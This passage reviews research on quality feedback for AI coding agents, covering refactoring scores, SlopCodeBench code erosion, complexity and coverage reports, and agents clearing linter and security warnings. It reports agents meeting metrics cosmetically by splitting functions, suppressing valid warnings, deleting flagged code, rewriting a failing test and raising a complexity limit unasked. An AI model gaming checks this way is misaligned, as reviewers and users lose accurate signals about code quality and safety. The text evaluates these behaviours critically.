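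This complicates Borg's conclusion that agents need CodeHealth guidance. The same model made many structural improvements without a score, so something about the agent set-up was limiting it. Borg and colleagues think Anthropic deliberately made Claude Code cautious. Claude Code may also have stuck to renaming because it was asked to refactor folders of up to 400 files, whereas Sonnet got one file at a time. Part of the jump from 5.7% to 52% may therefore reflect an unusually low baseline.

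### CodeScene's interest

Borg leads research at CodeScene, and *From Cosmetic to Structural* declares his employment there as a conflict of interest. The other two researchers work at Lund University. The paper publishes its prompts, data and failures, including results unfavourable to the product.

CodeScene is less careful in its marketing. Its product page for the tool in the experiment, *CodeHealth™ MCP Server*, says that fix rates reach 90–100% with guidance. In the paired experiment, guided runs cut Large Method smells in Java by 96% but Complex Method smells by only 49%. CodeScene recommends stronger models than Qwen, but even in Borg's Claude Code results nearly half the files kept at least one smell. The page also says *Code for Machines* shows that unhealthy code raises the risk of defects by at least 60%, but the largest difference between healthy and unhealthy files in that study's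 main comparison is 44%, for Qwen.

The same page advises customers to aim for a score of 9.5 and ideally a perfect 10. In that range, the Qwen agent repeatedly rewrote a file without benefit. A target that high also gives an agent a reason to split code that is already clear.

### Contest programs and real repositories

Contest code suits an experiment because the tests are thorough and each program stands alone, but it is a poor basis for studying maintainability. Contestants write under time pressure and rarely look at a solution again, and Borg and colleagues say some of the snippets in their data would never enter a production repository. Such code is full of obvious faults, which probably makes the score easy to raise. No other files depend on it, either. In a real system, extracting a class or changing a method's parameters can break callers elsewhere, and much of the difficulty of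 maintenance comes from those dependencies.

In *Software Engineering LLMs*, Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), a group outside CodeScene, ran OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol on five open-source repositories, with a total budget of $1,500. The agent could write extra tests where needed, and it kept a change only if the project's tests passed and CodeHealth rose. It accepted 93 changes and rejected 15.

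The whole-repository scores rose by between 0.10 and 1.76 points. Four of the five gains were 0.50 or less, and three runs used up their budgets before finishing. The work took nearly 99 hours and 2.18 billion tokens. The biggest gain was in Dateutil, a date-handling library that had the lowest starting score, 3.88, and ended at 5.64. One library isn't enough to overturn the break-even results, but its gain suggests that bad code is less of an obstacle when the agent can run tests and discard changes that fail.

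Ebrahimi and colleagues have a reason to stress how modest these gains are, because they use them to argue for their own approach, which trains models to refactor better. They also cite a much better result from CodeScene's founder, Adam Tornhill, who reported raising the CodeHealth of a 300,000-line codebase from 5.6 to 10 in three weeks, for about $4,000 in model costs. His project had its own refactoring playbook, which he revised as he worked, and specialised checks that the code's behaviour stayed the same. Ebrahimi and colleagues deliberately left out a playbook because their company could not build one for every repository.

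## Complexity and coverage reports during long coding runs

The agents in these refactoring experiments started from finished code, but an agent that writes a program and keeps extending it has to build on its own earlier shortcuts. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured how code changes during this kind of work. Chapados and colleagues then tested whether measuring the code regularly can stop it from getting worse.

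### Agents that extend their own code

SlopCodeBench has 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At a problem's first checkpoint, the agent gets a specification and an empty folder. At each later checkpoint, it gets a new specification and the code it wrote before, but not the earlier conversation, so it has to work out its earlier design from the files. One problem asks for a code search tool. The first version only has to find exact text and regular expression matches in Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches that match the structure of code, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout the first version will have to rewrite much of it.

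The specifications describe only the program's external behaviour, which leaves the design to the agent. The agent never sees the tests. A checkpoint counts as strictly solved if the code passes all its tests, including those from earlier checkpoints. The best of the 15 models in the paper, GPT 5.5, strictly solved 14.8% of checkpoints, and no model solved every checkpoint of any problem.

Orlanski and colleagues tracked two measures of quality: the erosion index, which is the share of complexity in functions with a complexity above 10, and verbosity, which is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. Bigger programs naturally have a larger number of complex functions, but the erosion index is a share,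 so it would stay level if the new code resembled the old.

For example, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a 38-line `main` function for a command-line program called forge, using Python's standard library to read the options. By the eighth and last checkpoint, the function had grown to 240 lines and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced the library call with a hand-written loop. It gave each of seven options its own pair of nearly identical branches and never wrote a helper to handle them all.

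The researchers took the same measurements in 473 open-source Python repositories. On average, complex functions held 34% of the complexity in these repositories, compared with 68% in the agents' code. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the repositories, and the agents' erosion grew about five times as fast per step. However, an agent's step is a checkpoint that adds a whole feature, while a repository's step is the gap between two commits in a sample of up to 30 from its history, which could be days or years. Many of the repositories are also far larger, and growth tends to dilute the index. These differences make the growth rates hard to compare, but they probably don't explain why complex functions held twice the share of complexity in the agents' code.

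It is less clear that erosion made the agents' later work harder. Its correlation with the next checkpoint's pass rate was −0.018, which is practically zero, and with that checkpoint's cost it was 0.167. A plain line count predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. Nine versions of the index with different thresholds and length weightings gave much the same result. A score should predict these outcomes better than a line count before a team makes it a target, and on this evidence the erosion index doesn't. Lower erosion might still help a person who has to read a 240-line `main`.

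Newer models still have the problem. On the *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra has the highest strict solve rate, at 16.3%. Its erosion is 0.56 at the highest effort setting and 0.70 at medium effort, while Claude Opus 5.5's is 0.50 and 0.70. Verbosity has improved more. Astra's is 0.16 at the highest setting, below the average of 0.19 for the human repositories. The two figures may not be comparable, because the leaderboard lists more patterns of wasteful code than the paper did.

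### Instructions to write clean code

The easiest remedy is to ask for better code. Orlanski and colleagues tried two prompts on three OpenAI models. The "anti-slop" prompt listed things to avoid, such as oversized functions, heavy nesting and trivial wrappers. The "plan-first" prompt told the model to plan before writing any code, then write a simple solution, then refactor.

The anti-slop prompt lowered average erosion from 0.64 to 0.42 for GPT 5.3 Codex, from 0.51 to 0.28 for GPT 5.4 and from 0.49 to 0.21 for GPT 5.5. The reduced figures for GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 are below the human average. The code started cleaner with the prompt but still mostly got worse, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better code than it started with.

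The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average. The strict solve rate fell by an average of 2.4 points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with the plan-first prompt. Most of that loss came from GPT 5.5, whose rate fell from 14.8% to 9.2% with the anti-slop prompt and 8.2% with the plan-first prompt. The agent receives such a prompt once per checkpoint, before it starts writing, so the prompt can't identify a function that has just grown too large.

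### Five kinds of message

Chapados and colleagues' harness can, because it measures the changed functions after every turn in which the agent edits code. They compared five conditions:

| Condition | Message after each turn that changes code |
|---|---|
| No message | None |
| Reminder | General advice on readable and testable code |
| Complexity | The same advice, plus a list of changed functions with complexity above 6 |
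| Coverage | The same advice, plus a list of changed functions with new or edited lines that the agent's own tests don't execute |
| Both | The same advice, plus both lists |

The reminder is the most useful part of this design, because a message about readability after every edit might improve the code through repetition alone, without any measurements. The last four conditions give the same advice on the same schedule, so comparing the complexity condition with the reminder shows what the report adds. The comparison does not show which part of the report matters, because the reminder never mentions the limit of 6 and no condition stated the limit without measuring anything. Stating the limit may therefore explain some of the difference.

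The researchers ran four models through all five conditions. Two are proprietary (Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna) and two have open weights (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). The researchers used three benchmarks. In Commit0, the agent rebuilds a Python library from its specification, and the experiment covered 25 libraries. For SlopCodeBench, they kept 35 of the 36 problems. In SWE-EVO, the agent updates an existing project to its next release, and the experiment covered 35 updates from six projects. They launched 4,700 runs in total.

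### Erosion by model

The complexity report lowered erosion for every model on the first two benchmarks, and every 95% interval excluded zero. The table shows the effect of the reminder compared with no message, the erosion that remained with the reminder, and the further effect of adding the complexity report.

| Benchmark | Model | Effect of reminder | Erosion with reminder | Further effect of report |
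|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | DeepSeek | −0.002 | 0.251 | −0.123 |
| Commit0 | GLM | −0.021 | 0.231 | −0.120 |
| Commit0 | Haiku | −0.078 | 0.122 | −0.070 |
| Commit0 | Luna | −0.036 | 0.311 | −0.266 |
| SlopCodeBench | DeepSeek | −0.202 | 0.430 | −0.428 |
| SlopCodeBench | GLM | −0.180 | 0.530 | −0.529 |
| SlopCodeBench | Haiku | −0.383 | 0.046 | −0.045 |
| SlopCodeBench | Luna | −0.133 | 0.696 | −0.692 |

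On SlopCodeBench, the report removed nearly all the erosion that the reminder had left. Average erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint, without the steady decline that Orlanski and colleagues saw with their prompts. The low scores are partly a matter of definition, because an agent that brings every function down to the report's limit of 6 automatically scores zero.

Haiku's results show why the reminder condition was needed. The reminder alone cut its erosion on SlopCodeBench by 0.383, and adding the report cut it by only another 0.046. If the experiment had compared the report only with no message, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from the measurement. For Luna, the reminder had little effect and the report produced most of the improvement. The researchers also averaged the effects across the four models, but the effects differ fifteenfold, so the average does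 not represent any of the models well.

The effects were much smaller on SWE-EVO, where the agent never touched most of the final code. Erosion started at about 0.330 on average, and was 0.003 to 0.011 lower with the complexity report than with the reminder. Only DeepSeek's and Luna's intervals excluded zero. The experiment had little power to detect an effect here because 21 of the 35 updates came from a single project.

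Agents acted on the reports. With the complexity report, they re-edited 54–88% of the flagged functions on Commit0 and 87–94% on SlopCodeBench. By the end of the run, 46–94% of flagged functions on Commit0 and 94–97% on SlopCodeBench met the limit. Agents given only the reminder were not told the limit. They returned to 20–49% of their over-limit functions on Commit0 and 38–60% on SlopCodeBench, but at most 18% ended under the limit.

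### Putting the helpers back

An agent can meet the limit by moving branches into helpers without removing any of them. To see how much this mattered, Chapados and colleagues recalculated erosion as if every function called from only one place were part of its caller. Under this calculation, splitting a complex function into single-use helpers no longer lowers its complexity, but actually simplifying it still does.

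They inlined the code from both conditions in this way so that ordinary helper functions wouldn't count against the complexity report alone. They also counted the branches in each whole program, a total that splitting functions cannot reduce. The table compares the complexity report with the reminder.

| Benchmark | Model | Erosion difference | After inlining | Change in branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
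| Commit0 | DeepSeek | −0.134 | −0.023 | +1% |
| Commit0 | GLM | −0.124 | −0.029 | 0% |
| Commit0 | Haiku | −0.065 | −0.011 | +4% |
| Commit0 | Luna | −0.268 | −0.075 | −16% |
| SlopCodeBench | DeepSeek | −0.424 | −0.044 | −16% |
| SlopCodeBench | GLM | −0.527 | −0.076 | −16% |
| SlopCodeBench | Haiku | −0.043 | −0.029 | −4% |
| SlopCodeBench | Luna | −0.692 | −0.063 | −14% |

Including the runs with both reports, 3–46% of the erosion difference remained after inlining on Commit0, and 8–18% remained on SlopCodeBench for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna. But about two-thirds of Haiku's small difference on SlopCodeBench remained in the runs with only the complexity report, and inlining slightly increased the difference in the runs with both reports.

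The researchers warn against concluding that at least 80% of the improvement on SlopCodeBench was cosmetic. They call the calculation a sensitivity check, which does not estimate the effect of splitting. Inlining undoes good splits as well as pointless ones, including helpers written under the reminder and, on Commit0, helpers written by the libraries' original developers. And when inlining makes most functions complex in both versions of a program, the index is near its maximum for both, which leaves little room for a difference.

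On Commit0, DeepSeek and GLM wrote about as many branches with the complexity report as without it, so their lower erosion came almost entirely from spreading the same decisions over more functions. On SlopCodeBench, three models wrote 14–16% fewer branches with the complexity report and 17–21% fewer with both reports. Their programs shrank by a smaller percentage, so they also had fewer branches per line. Replacing conditions with lookup tables can produce this result, while splitting functions can't. The messages suggested lookup tables, though agents in the reminder condition read the same suggestion.

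A program can also have fewer branches because it does less. The hidden tests on SlopCodeBench gave no sign of this, as the complexity report alone changed the share of tests passed by an average of 0.3 points (interval −1.2 to +1.8).

Other measures that the agents did not see mostly agree with the erosion results on SlopCodeBench. The benchmark's own erosion score fell for all four models, but this is hardly independent evidence because its formula is nearly the same as the one used for those results. Verbosity is a better check, and it improved for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna. With the complexity report, the hidden tests also executed a larger share of those three models' code. On Commit0, that share did not detectably increase for any model.

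### What "no detectable effect" on correctness allows

Chapados and colleagues report that complexity feedback reduced erosion without affecting correctness. On Commit0 and SlopCodeBench, they measured correctness as the share of hidden tests that the final code passed. On SlopCodeBench, this standard is much easier to meet than strictly solving a checkpoint, and agents given the reminder passed 67–78% of the tests. On SWE-EVO, correctness is the share of initially failing tests that the agent made pass, with a score of zero if it broke anything that should have kept working.

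The main comparison was between both reports and the reminder. The table gives the difference in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Commit0 | SlopCodeBench | SWE-EVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | +4.4 (−1.2 to +10.0) | −2.4 (−6.1 to +1.2) | +5.1 (−2.3 to +12.5) |
| GLM | +4.7 (−1.6 to +11.0) | 0.0 (−3.1 to +3.2) | +1.5 (−31.2 to +34.1) |
| Haiku | −2.3 (−10.2 to +5.6) | −5.8 (−15.9 to +4.3) | +0.4 (−8.1 to +9.0) |
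| Luna | +3.3 (−4.8 to +11.5) | −2.8 (−6.3 to +0.8) | +2.2 (−5.4 to +9.7) |
| Pooled | +3.1 (−0.1 to +6.3) | −1.7 (−3.6 to +0.1) | +2.7 (−0.2 to +5.6) |

Every interval includes zero, but most are too wide to rule out an effect that a team would care about. Haiku's interval on SlopCodeBench runs from a loss of 16 points to a gain of four, and GLM's result on SWE-EVO is almost uninformative. The paper notes that each benchmark has intervals compatible with a loss of six points or more, so "without affecting" is a stronger claim than the data support.

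SlopCodeBench gives some reason to suspect a small loss in tests passed. The researchers also fitted a mixed model to the number of tests passed in every run, allowing for differences between tasks and models. It gave an odds ratio of 0.82 for both reports compared with the reminder, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.96. If the code would otherwise pass a test 75% of the time, this ratio would lower the odds of passing from 3 to 1 to 2.46 to 1, or a pass rate of about 71%. The interval is entirely below 1, the value for no difference, whereas the interval for the pooled estimate in the table just includes zero.

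Missing results suggest the same conclusion. The SlopCodeBench analysis covers 1,318 of the 1,400 runs. Because it compares only completed runs, it leaves out any failures the feedback caused. The feedback may have caused such failures for DeepSeek and GLM, which each had 70 possible pairs of runs. With the complexity report, both runs produced final code in 64 pairs for DeepSeek and 62 for GLM, but with both reports, only 58 and 56 pairs did. Counting missing outcomes as zero changed the pooled difference from −1.7 to −4.0 points, while using a less extreme adverse value changed it to −2.3. The intervals for both adjusted estimates excluded zero.

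All of these warning signs come from the condition with both reports. The complexity report alone lowered erosion just as much on SlopCodeBench, and its pooled effect on tests passed was close to zero. The researchers did not publish the same missing-data check for it, but these results give a team that mainly wants simpler functions little reason to add the coverage report.

The apparent gain on Commit0 is fragile as well. It shrank from 3.1 to 2.0 points after the researchers added two more runs per library, and was only 0.1 points when they excluded runs whose final code was too broken for the hidden tests to load or finish. Both reports may have made such failures a little rarer, but they did not noticeably improve the code that worked.

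In an earlier experiment, reported in *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Generation with Complexity Metrics* (2025), feedback on complexity did raise pass rates on short, self-contained problems, most notably for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper suggests that BigCodeBench, with its more varied and intricate tasks, is less sensitive to such feedback. The experiment provides little evidence about current agents on long runs.

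Chapados and colleagues expect simpler code to help in larger codebases that agents extend for longer. They think the benefit doesn't show on current benchmarks, partly because pass rates on SlopCodeBench are "near saturation". That is hard to reconcile with agents failing between a fifth and a third of the tests. In Orlanski and colleagues' data, erosion also had a near-zero correlation with later pass rates, and Patel and colleagues found that complexity didn't predict which inherited code would cause trouble. Both results are evidence against an early benefit. Their claim about larger codebases may still be true, since nobody has yet tested it on a big enough codebase.

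### Coverage reports and their side effect

The coverage report did get agents to improve coverage, at least on SlopCodeBench. Of the functions that agents edited while some lines were untested, 38–95% later gained coverage, depending on the model, compared with 10–49% with the reminder. Agents responded less on Commit0, where DeepSeek did slightly worse with the report than with the reminder.

Coverage reports on their own also made the code more eroded. On SlopCodeBench, they raised the index by 0.067 for DeepSeek, 0.056 for GLM and 0.108 for Luna compared with the reminder. Haiku's increase of 0.014 could be chance. The agents received the same advice about nesting and helper functions in both conditions, so the coverage numbers seem to have weakened its effect. The index excludes test code, so complicated tests can't explain the increase. Perhaps the agents focused on the part of the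 message with a number in it, but the paper doesn't test this. Coverage reports had no detectable effect on correctness.

On SlopCodeBench, adding the complexity report reversed the increase, and both reports together lowered erosion about as much as the complexity report alone. On Commit0, adding the coverage report weakened the effect of the complexity report. DeepSeek's erosion fell by 0.123 with the complexity report alone but by only 0.070 with both. With both, it also returned to 36% of flagged functions instead of 54%. Agents gave less attention to complexity when they had both reports, for every model on both benchmarks.

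Coverage also takes longer to measure than complexity, because the harness has to rerun the agent's tests after each turn that changes code. For DeepSeek and GLM on Commit0, the reruns took less than 1% of the time the models spent working. On SlopCodeBench, where the agents' test suites were slower, the reruns took 33–44%. The text of the messages made up about 1% of the tokens or less.

### Wily and short repairs

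The other direct test of complexity feedback used much shorter tasks. In *Wily*, Shaw and Beheshti (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, each a real issue to fix in an open-source Python project. After each attempted patch, their analysis tool, Wily, reported to the agent how the code's complexity had changed, and the agent could then revise the patch. In the control condition, the agent learned only whether tests passed.

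Feedback reduced the average growth in complexity by 10–27% and the growth in lines of code by 8–23%. The share of issues resolved fell by less than 1.3 percentage points, or at most six of the 500 tasks. Patches written with and without feedback still added substantially more complexity than the human fixes did.

These figures suggest that complexity feedback also works with stronger models and on existing code, where Chapados and colleagues found only small effects. But the control agents got no advice about clean code, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the measurements from that of the accompanying reminder to write clean code. For Haiku on SlopCodeBench, the reminder accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

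The tasks also leave little room for code to deteriorate. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined a sample from the benchmark in which the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average. Each task starts from code that people wrote, and the agent never has to extend its own patch. Wily therefore shows that feedback can make a single repair less bulky, but not that it can keep a growing program in order.

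SWE-bench Verified itself has serious faults. OpenAI audited 27.6% of its tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Bad tests affect both conditions, so they distort the comparison less than they distort the absolute scores. They still make the resolution rate a poor way to detect harm, because a task that rejects correct patches can't distinguish a sound patch from one that the feedback has broken.

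OpenAI also found signs that models had seen some of the tasks in training, which may affect the complexity results more. An agent that remembers the published fix can reproduce the human patch with or without the feedback, so the feedback would appear to have less effect than it does on unfamiliar code. Switching to SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark's intended successor, would solve only part of the problem, since OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken too.

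## Clearing analyser warnings by fixing or suppressing them

A linter or security analyser gives an agent a list of warnings to clear, rather than a number to reduce as a complexity report does. The agent can clear a warning by fixing the underlying problem, rewriting the code so that the rule no longer matches, deleting the code, or suppressing the warning.

### The repair loop

Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *CodeCureAgent*, describe an agent that clears SonarQube warnings from Java projects. It works through them one at a time:

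1. SonarQube analyses the project and lists its warnings.
2. The agent receives one warning, with its rule, file, line and message. It can read the rule's documentation, open files and search for every use of a name.
3. The agent proposes an edit, which may cover several files.
4. The harness applies the edit and builds the project.
5. If the build succeeds, SonarQube runs again. The warning must be gone, and no new warnings may have appeared.
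6. If the analysis is clean, the project's tests run.
7. The harness accepts an edit that passes all three checks. Otherwise it sends the agent the error messages, and the agent tries again until it has used up its budget.

The harness matches old lines to new ones before comparing the second analysis report with the first, because edits can move lines. If an edit adds ten lines at the top of a file, every old warning further down has a new line number, and a simple comparison would count each one as both fixed and newly introduced.

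One run on OpenTripPlanner, a journey planner, shows how the agent uses the feedback. SonarQube had flagged code that unpacked archive files without limiting their size, which lets an attacker send a tiny file that expands until it exhausts the machine. The agent added limits on size and compression ratio. Several attempts didn't compile, and one that did repeated a piece of text often enough to trigger another warning. After the agent fixed that, two tests failed because their archives exceeded the new ratio, so it raised the ratio until they passed. The code is probably safer, but the final ratio limit depends on which archives happened to be in the tests.

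### Four ways to clear one warning

Wadhwa, Pradhan and colleagues (2023), in *Frustrated with Code Quality Issues?*, give the example of a Python function that separates the header of each file from the lines below it. Slightly shortened, it reads:

```python
def separate_headers(files):
    for file in files:
        lines = iter(file)
        header = next(lines)
        yield header, list(lines)
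```

CodeQL flags the call to `next`, which fetches the first line. An empty file has no first line, so the call raises an error, and in current versions of Python this stops the whole import. CodeQL's documentation recommends catching the error. Suppose that the files contain suppliers' invoices and that an empty file means a transfer has failed. An agent could then clear the warning in four ways:

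| Response | What the agent writes | What happens with an empty file |
|---|---|---|
| Real fix | Code that catches the error, adds the file to a list of failed transfers and moves on | Somebody asks the supplier to send it again |
| Fix that only satisfies the rule | Code that catches the error and moves on | The invoices go missing and nobody notices |
| Justified suppression | A comment that switches off the warning because the calling code rejects empty files, which it does | The function never receives one |
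| Unjustified suppression | The same comment, although the calling code checks nothing | The import crashes, as it did before |

All four responses bring the warning count to zero, and they pass the project's tests unless a test uses an empty file. Catching the error and moving on does the most damage, because a crash would at least have alerted somebody to the missing invoices. Patel and colleagues found that error-handling changes like this helped predict when agent code would be harder to build on.

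The corrected version that Wadhwa and colleagues print also skips empty files, with a comment to ignore them. That is a good fix if empty files are harmless in the program. The agent can't tell from the flagged function alone whether they are harmless, so it has to read the code that calls the function or ask somebody.

The two suppressions look identical in the list of changes and differ only in whether the stated reason is true. A reviewer can check that by reading the calling code. If the comment gave no reason, the reviewer would have to work out from scratch whether the suppression was justified.

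### Suppression in CodeCureAgent

CodeCureAgent decides whether a warning deserves a fix before it edits anything. A separate sub-agent gathers context and checks whether the rule applies, whether the developer may have violated it on purpose, and whether a fix is possible without breaking existing behaviour. It then labels the warning true or false. A warning labelled false may therefore be one that SonarQube raised correctly but that the developer had good reason to ignore.

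In Amidst, another of the Java projects, SonarQube warned that a method passed two arguments in the wrong order. The method checks whether one version is newer than another by calling the opposite check with the arguments swapped. The agent looked up every use of both methods, concluded that the swap was deliberate and suppressed the warning. In a different project, SonarQube flagged a field as unused and recommended removing it. A library was generating code that used the field, so removing it would have broken the program.

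SonarQube offers two ways to suppress a Java warning. A `NOSONAR` comment hides every warning on one line, while an annotation hides warnings from one rule throughout a method or class. Joos and colleagues told the agent to prefer the comment, because an annotation on a class also hides violations added later. But the comment would also hide the warning about a security flaw that later appears on the same line. Pylint and ESLint can both restrict a suppression to one rule on one line, which is safer than either SonarQube option.

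The researchers tested the system on 1,000 warnings from 106 projects, using GPT-4.1 mini. The system labelled 696 warnings true and 304 false, and 968 of its edits passed all three checks. On average, each warning cost 2.9 cents and took 4.4 minutes. One of the researchers also inspected 291 results by hand, one for each rule in the data, and judged that the agent had handled 251 (86.3%) correctly.

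They then removed the checks one by one:

| Checks before acceptance | Accepted edits that would pass all three checks | Accepted edits that would fail at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Build, analysis and tests | 968 | 0 |
| Build and analysis | 961 | 9 |
| Build only | 861 | 123 |
| None | 751 | 249 |

Without any checks, the system would have accepted 249 edits that the full set rejects. The paper calls them incorrect fixes, but nobody reviewed them by hand, and some may only have introduced another minor warning. The checks also raise the number of good edits from 751 to 968, because the agent can use the error messages to repair a failed attempt.

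Tests made surprisingly little difference. About 88% of the warnings were code smells, and fixing a smell often doesn't change the code's behaviour, so there may have been little for the tests to catch. Thin test suites would also produce this result.

The checks do almost nothing to stop a bad suppression, because a comment can't break the build or fail a test, and it removes the warning by design. The agent labelled 304 warnings false, and 303 of them ended in an accepted edit. The only real safeguard is the label, and in the hand-checked sample 19 of 100 "false" labels were wrong, compared with 5 of 191 "true" labels. Each of those 19 mistakes would hide a valid warning. Joos and colleagues consider this the milder kind of error because the program's behaviour doesn't change. That is fair when the warning is about an untidy name, but suppressing a warning about a security flaw also keeps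 the flaw out of every later report.

The agent may also edit the tests. In one run, a SonarQube rule called for the operating system's own line ending instead of a plain line feed. A test that simulated Windows then failed, and the agent rewrote the test to accept either ending. The old test may well have been right, because the program, WebLogic Monitoring Exporter, produces data for Prometheus, a monitoring system whose text format requires a plain line feed on every platform. Joos and colleagues nevertheless present the change as a success in which the agent corrected a faulty test. If an agent can rewrite a failing test without review, the test no longer protects the behaviour it was written for.

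CodeCureAgent has instructions to suppress false warnings, so its 304 labels don't measure how often an agent suppresses warnings unasked. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* describes a closer case, a dashboard project in which agents often raised the complexity limit when no message told them to treat this as a rare exception. A team can count such changes in its own repository and require a person to approve each one, which takes little work if the changes are rare.

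### Revisions that CodeQL passed and reviewers rejected

An earlier system, CORE, shows that a change can clear an analyser's warnings and still be far from acceptable. Wadhwa and colleagues built it in 2023 using GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a strong model for writing code. The model received a file with a CodeQL warning and the documentation's advice, and wrote ten revisions. CORE discarded those that still triggered the warning, and GPT-4 ranked the rest.

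Fifteen developers reviewed 2,397 revisions that had passed CodeQL and rejected 1,321 of them (55.11%). Each file could have up to ten revisions, and 320 of the 453 files (70.64%) had at least one that a reviewer accepted. A developer choosing among each file's revisions would therefore have done better than the rejection rate suggests, and a loop that kept the first revision to pass CodeQL might have done worse than one that let a developer choose.

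Not all the rejected revisions were broken, since the reviewers were told to reject unrelated changes, such as a renamed variable, and anything they were unsure about. But some revisions did make the code worse. One warning concerned a class that extended Python's dictionary with two new attributes but ignored them when comparing objects. Some revisions, which CodeQL accepted, added a comparison that covered the attributes but left out the dictionary's contents, so two objects holding completely different data could count as equal.

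GPT-4's ranking helped a little. Reviewers still rejected nearly half (47.55%) of the revisions it rated most highly, compared with 82.57% of those it advised against.

Joos and colleagues reran CORE with the newer GPT-4.1 mini on their own set of 1,000 Java warnings. Its revisions passed the build, the analysis and the tests for 67.6% of the warnings, compared with 96.8% for CodeCureAgent. Part of that gap comes from suppression, which CORE does not use. Among the warnings that CodeCureAgent labelled true, CORE's rate was 75.6% and CodeCureAgent's was 95.6%. CORE also can't edit more than one file or use feedback from a failed build, and a better model alone doesn't make up for those limits.

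### Sorald and the private constructor

Sorald repairs SonarQube warnings without a language model, using a template that its developers wrote by hand for each rule. Each template is designed only to satisfy its rule. Liyanage, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *On the need to perform comprehensive evaluations of automated program repair benchmarks*, ran Sorald on 2,393 Java files from Stack Overflow. The files contained 3,529 violations of rules that Sorald can repair.

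Sorald removed 3,423 of the violations, or 97%. Afterwards, 61 files no longer compiled, and 1,962 of the 8,212 tests that had previously passed now failed.

Nearly half of the violations came from one rule, which says that a utility class should not have a public constructor. Such a class only groups related functions, so there is no reason to create objects from it. Sorald's template adds an empty private constructor, which stops other classes from creating objects. This is the correct repair for a genuine utility class, but Sorald didn't check whether other code extended the class or created objects from it, and the change broke any code that did.

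The test failures look worse than they are. In 1,694 of the 1,962 cases, a test tried to use something that was now private, mainly one of these constructors. A program had generated the tests from the original files, so many of them probably created an object only because the class allowed it. For a genuine utility class, the repair is meant to make such a test fail. Excluding these cases reduces the failure rate from 24% to about 3%.

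Most of the remaining failures came from the files that no longer compiled, which a single build would have caught. In 78 cases the code ran but gave a wrong result or no longer raised an expected error. Sorald had sometimes deleted a variable that the program still needed, and in some files it had removed all the code.

Liyanage and colleagues also report 2,120 new violations, mostly minor ones such as indentation and the order of class members. Only 250 of the 326 they checked in a sample were genuine, so the true total is probably closer to 1,600. Sorald would still have removed about twice as many violations as it added, but a team that measured only the targeted rules would have seen none of the new ones.

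A language model can look at how the rest of the program uses a class, which a fixed template can't. In the tests by Joos and colleagues, Sorald's rules covered 62 of the 1,000 warnings. Obeying the rule would have broken the code in six of those cases. CodeCureAgent's edits passed the checks for all 62, while Sorald's passed for 43.

### Deleting the vulnerable lines

Tessa and colleagues suspected that PromSec's revision loop clears some warnings by removing code. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, checked this by reading the programs. PromSec's analyser is Bandit, which looks for security flaws in Python. With the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, 146 programs worked but had security warnings before PromSec revised them. Afterwards, 63 of them had no warnings but no longer worked, and in 58 of those 63, PromSec had removed the code that caused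 the warnings.

Dai and colleagues show a program reduced to its imports and a function declaration, which would pass any security check. It came from CodeGuard+, which steers the model as it writes and doesn't run an analyser in a loop. Removed code explained between 60% and 75% of the cases in which a program lost both its warnings and its functionality under CodeGuard+ and the two other techniques without such a loop. So repeated analysis isn't the only cause of deletion, although PromSec had the highest share, at 92%.

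PromSec also broke 70% of the working programs that had no warnings to begin with. It rewrites the original request and has the model generate the program again, which gives the model another chance to get the task wrong. PromSec broke far fewer programs with GPT-4o, a stronger model. In that case, 8% of the working programs with warnings lost their warnings but stopped working, and 17% of those without warnings stopped working.

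Evaluating security and functionality separately hides this trade-off. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, PromSec raised the share of programs that Bandit classified as secure from 75% to 85%, but the share that passed all their tests fell from 51% to 32%. The share that passed both the tests and the checks of three analysers fell from 32% to 24%.

### Measuring with a second analyser

After an agent has worked through one analyser's warnings, a different analyser rates the code less favourably. In *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?*, Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues (2023) used Bandit to guide repairs and then measured the code with both Bandit and CodeQL. In their method, FDSP, the model reads Bandit's report, suggests several solutions, and tries each one repeatedly until Bandit finds nothing or the attempts run out.

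The table shows the share of GPT-4's programs that each analyser flagged, on 470 tasks taken from Stack Overflow.

| Method | Bandit | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 40.2% | 17.9% |
| Asking the model to fix any security issue, without a report | 25.1% | 9.6% |
| Giving the model Bandit's report | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| FDSP | 7.4% | 7.7% |

Alrashedy and colleagues report that FDSP improved on the original code by 32.7 percentage points on Bandit and 10.2 on CodeQL, which was not used in the loop. The figures aren't directly comparable because CodeQL flagged fewer programs at the start. In relative terms, FDSP cut the number of flagged programs by about 82% on Bandit and 57% on CodeQL.

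FDSP did 17.7 points better on Bandit than simply asking GPT-4 to fix any security issue, but only 1.9 points better on CodeQL. On the paper's two smaller sets of tasks, the plain request left fewer CodeQL warnings than FDSP did. Most of the improvement from giving GPT-4 Bandit's report therefore appeared only in Bandit's results.

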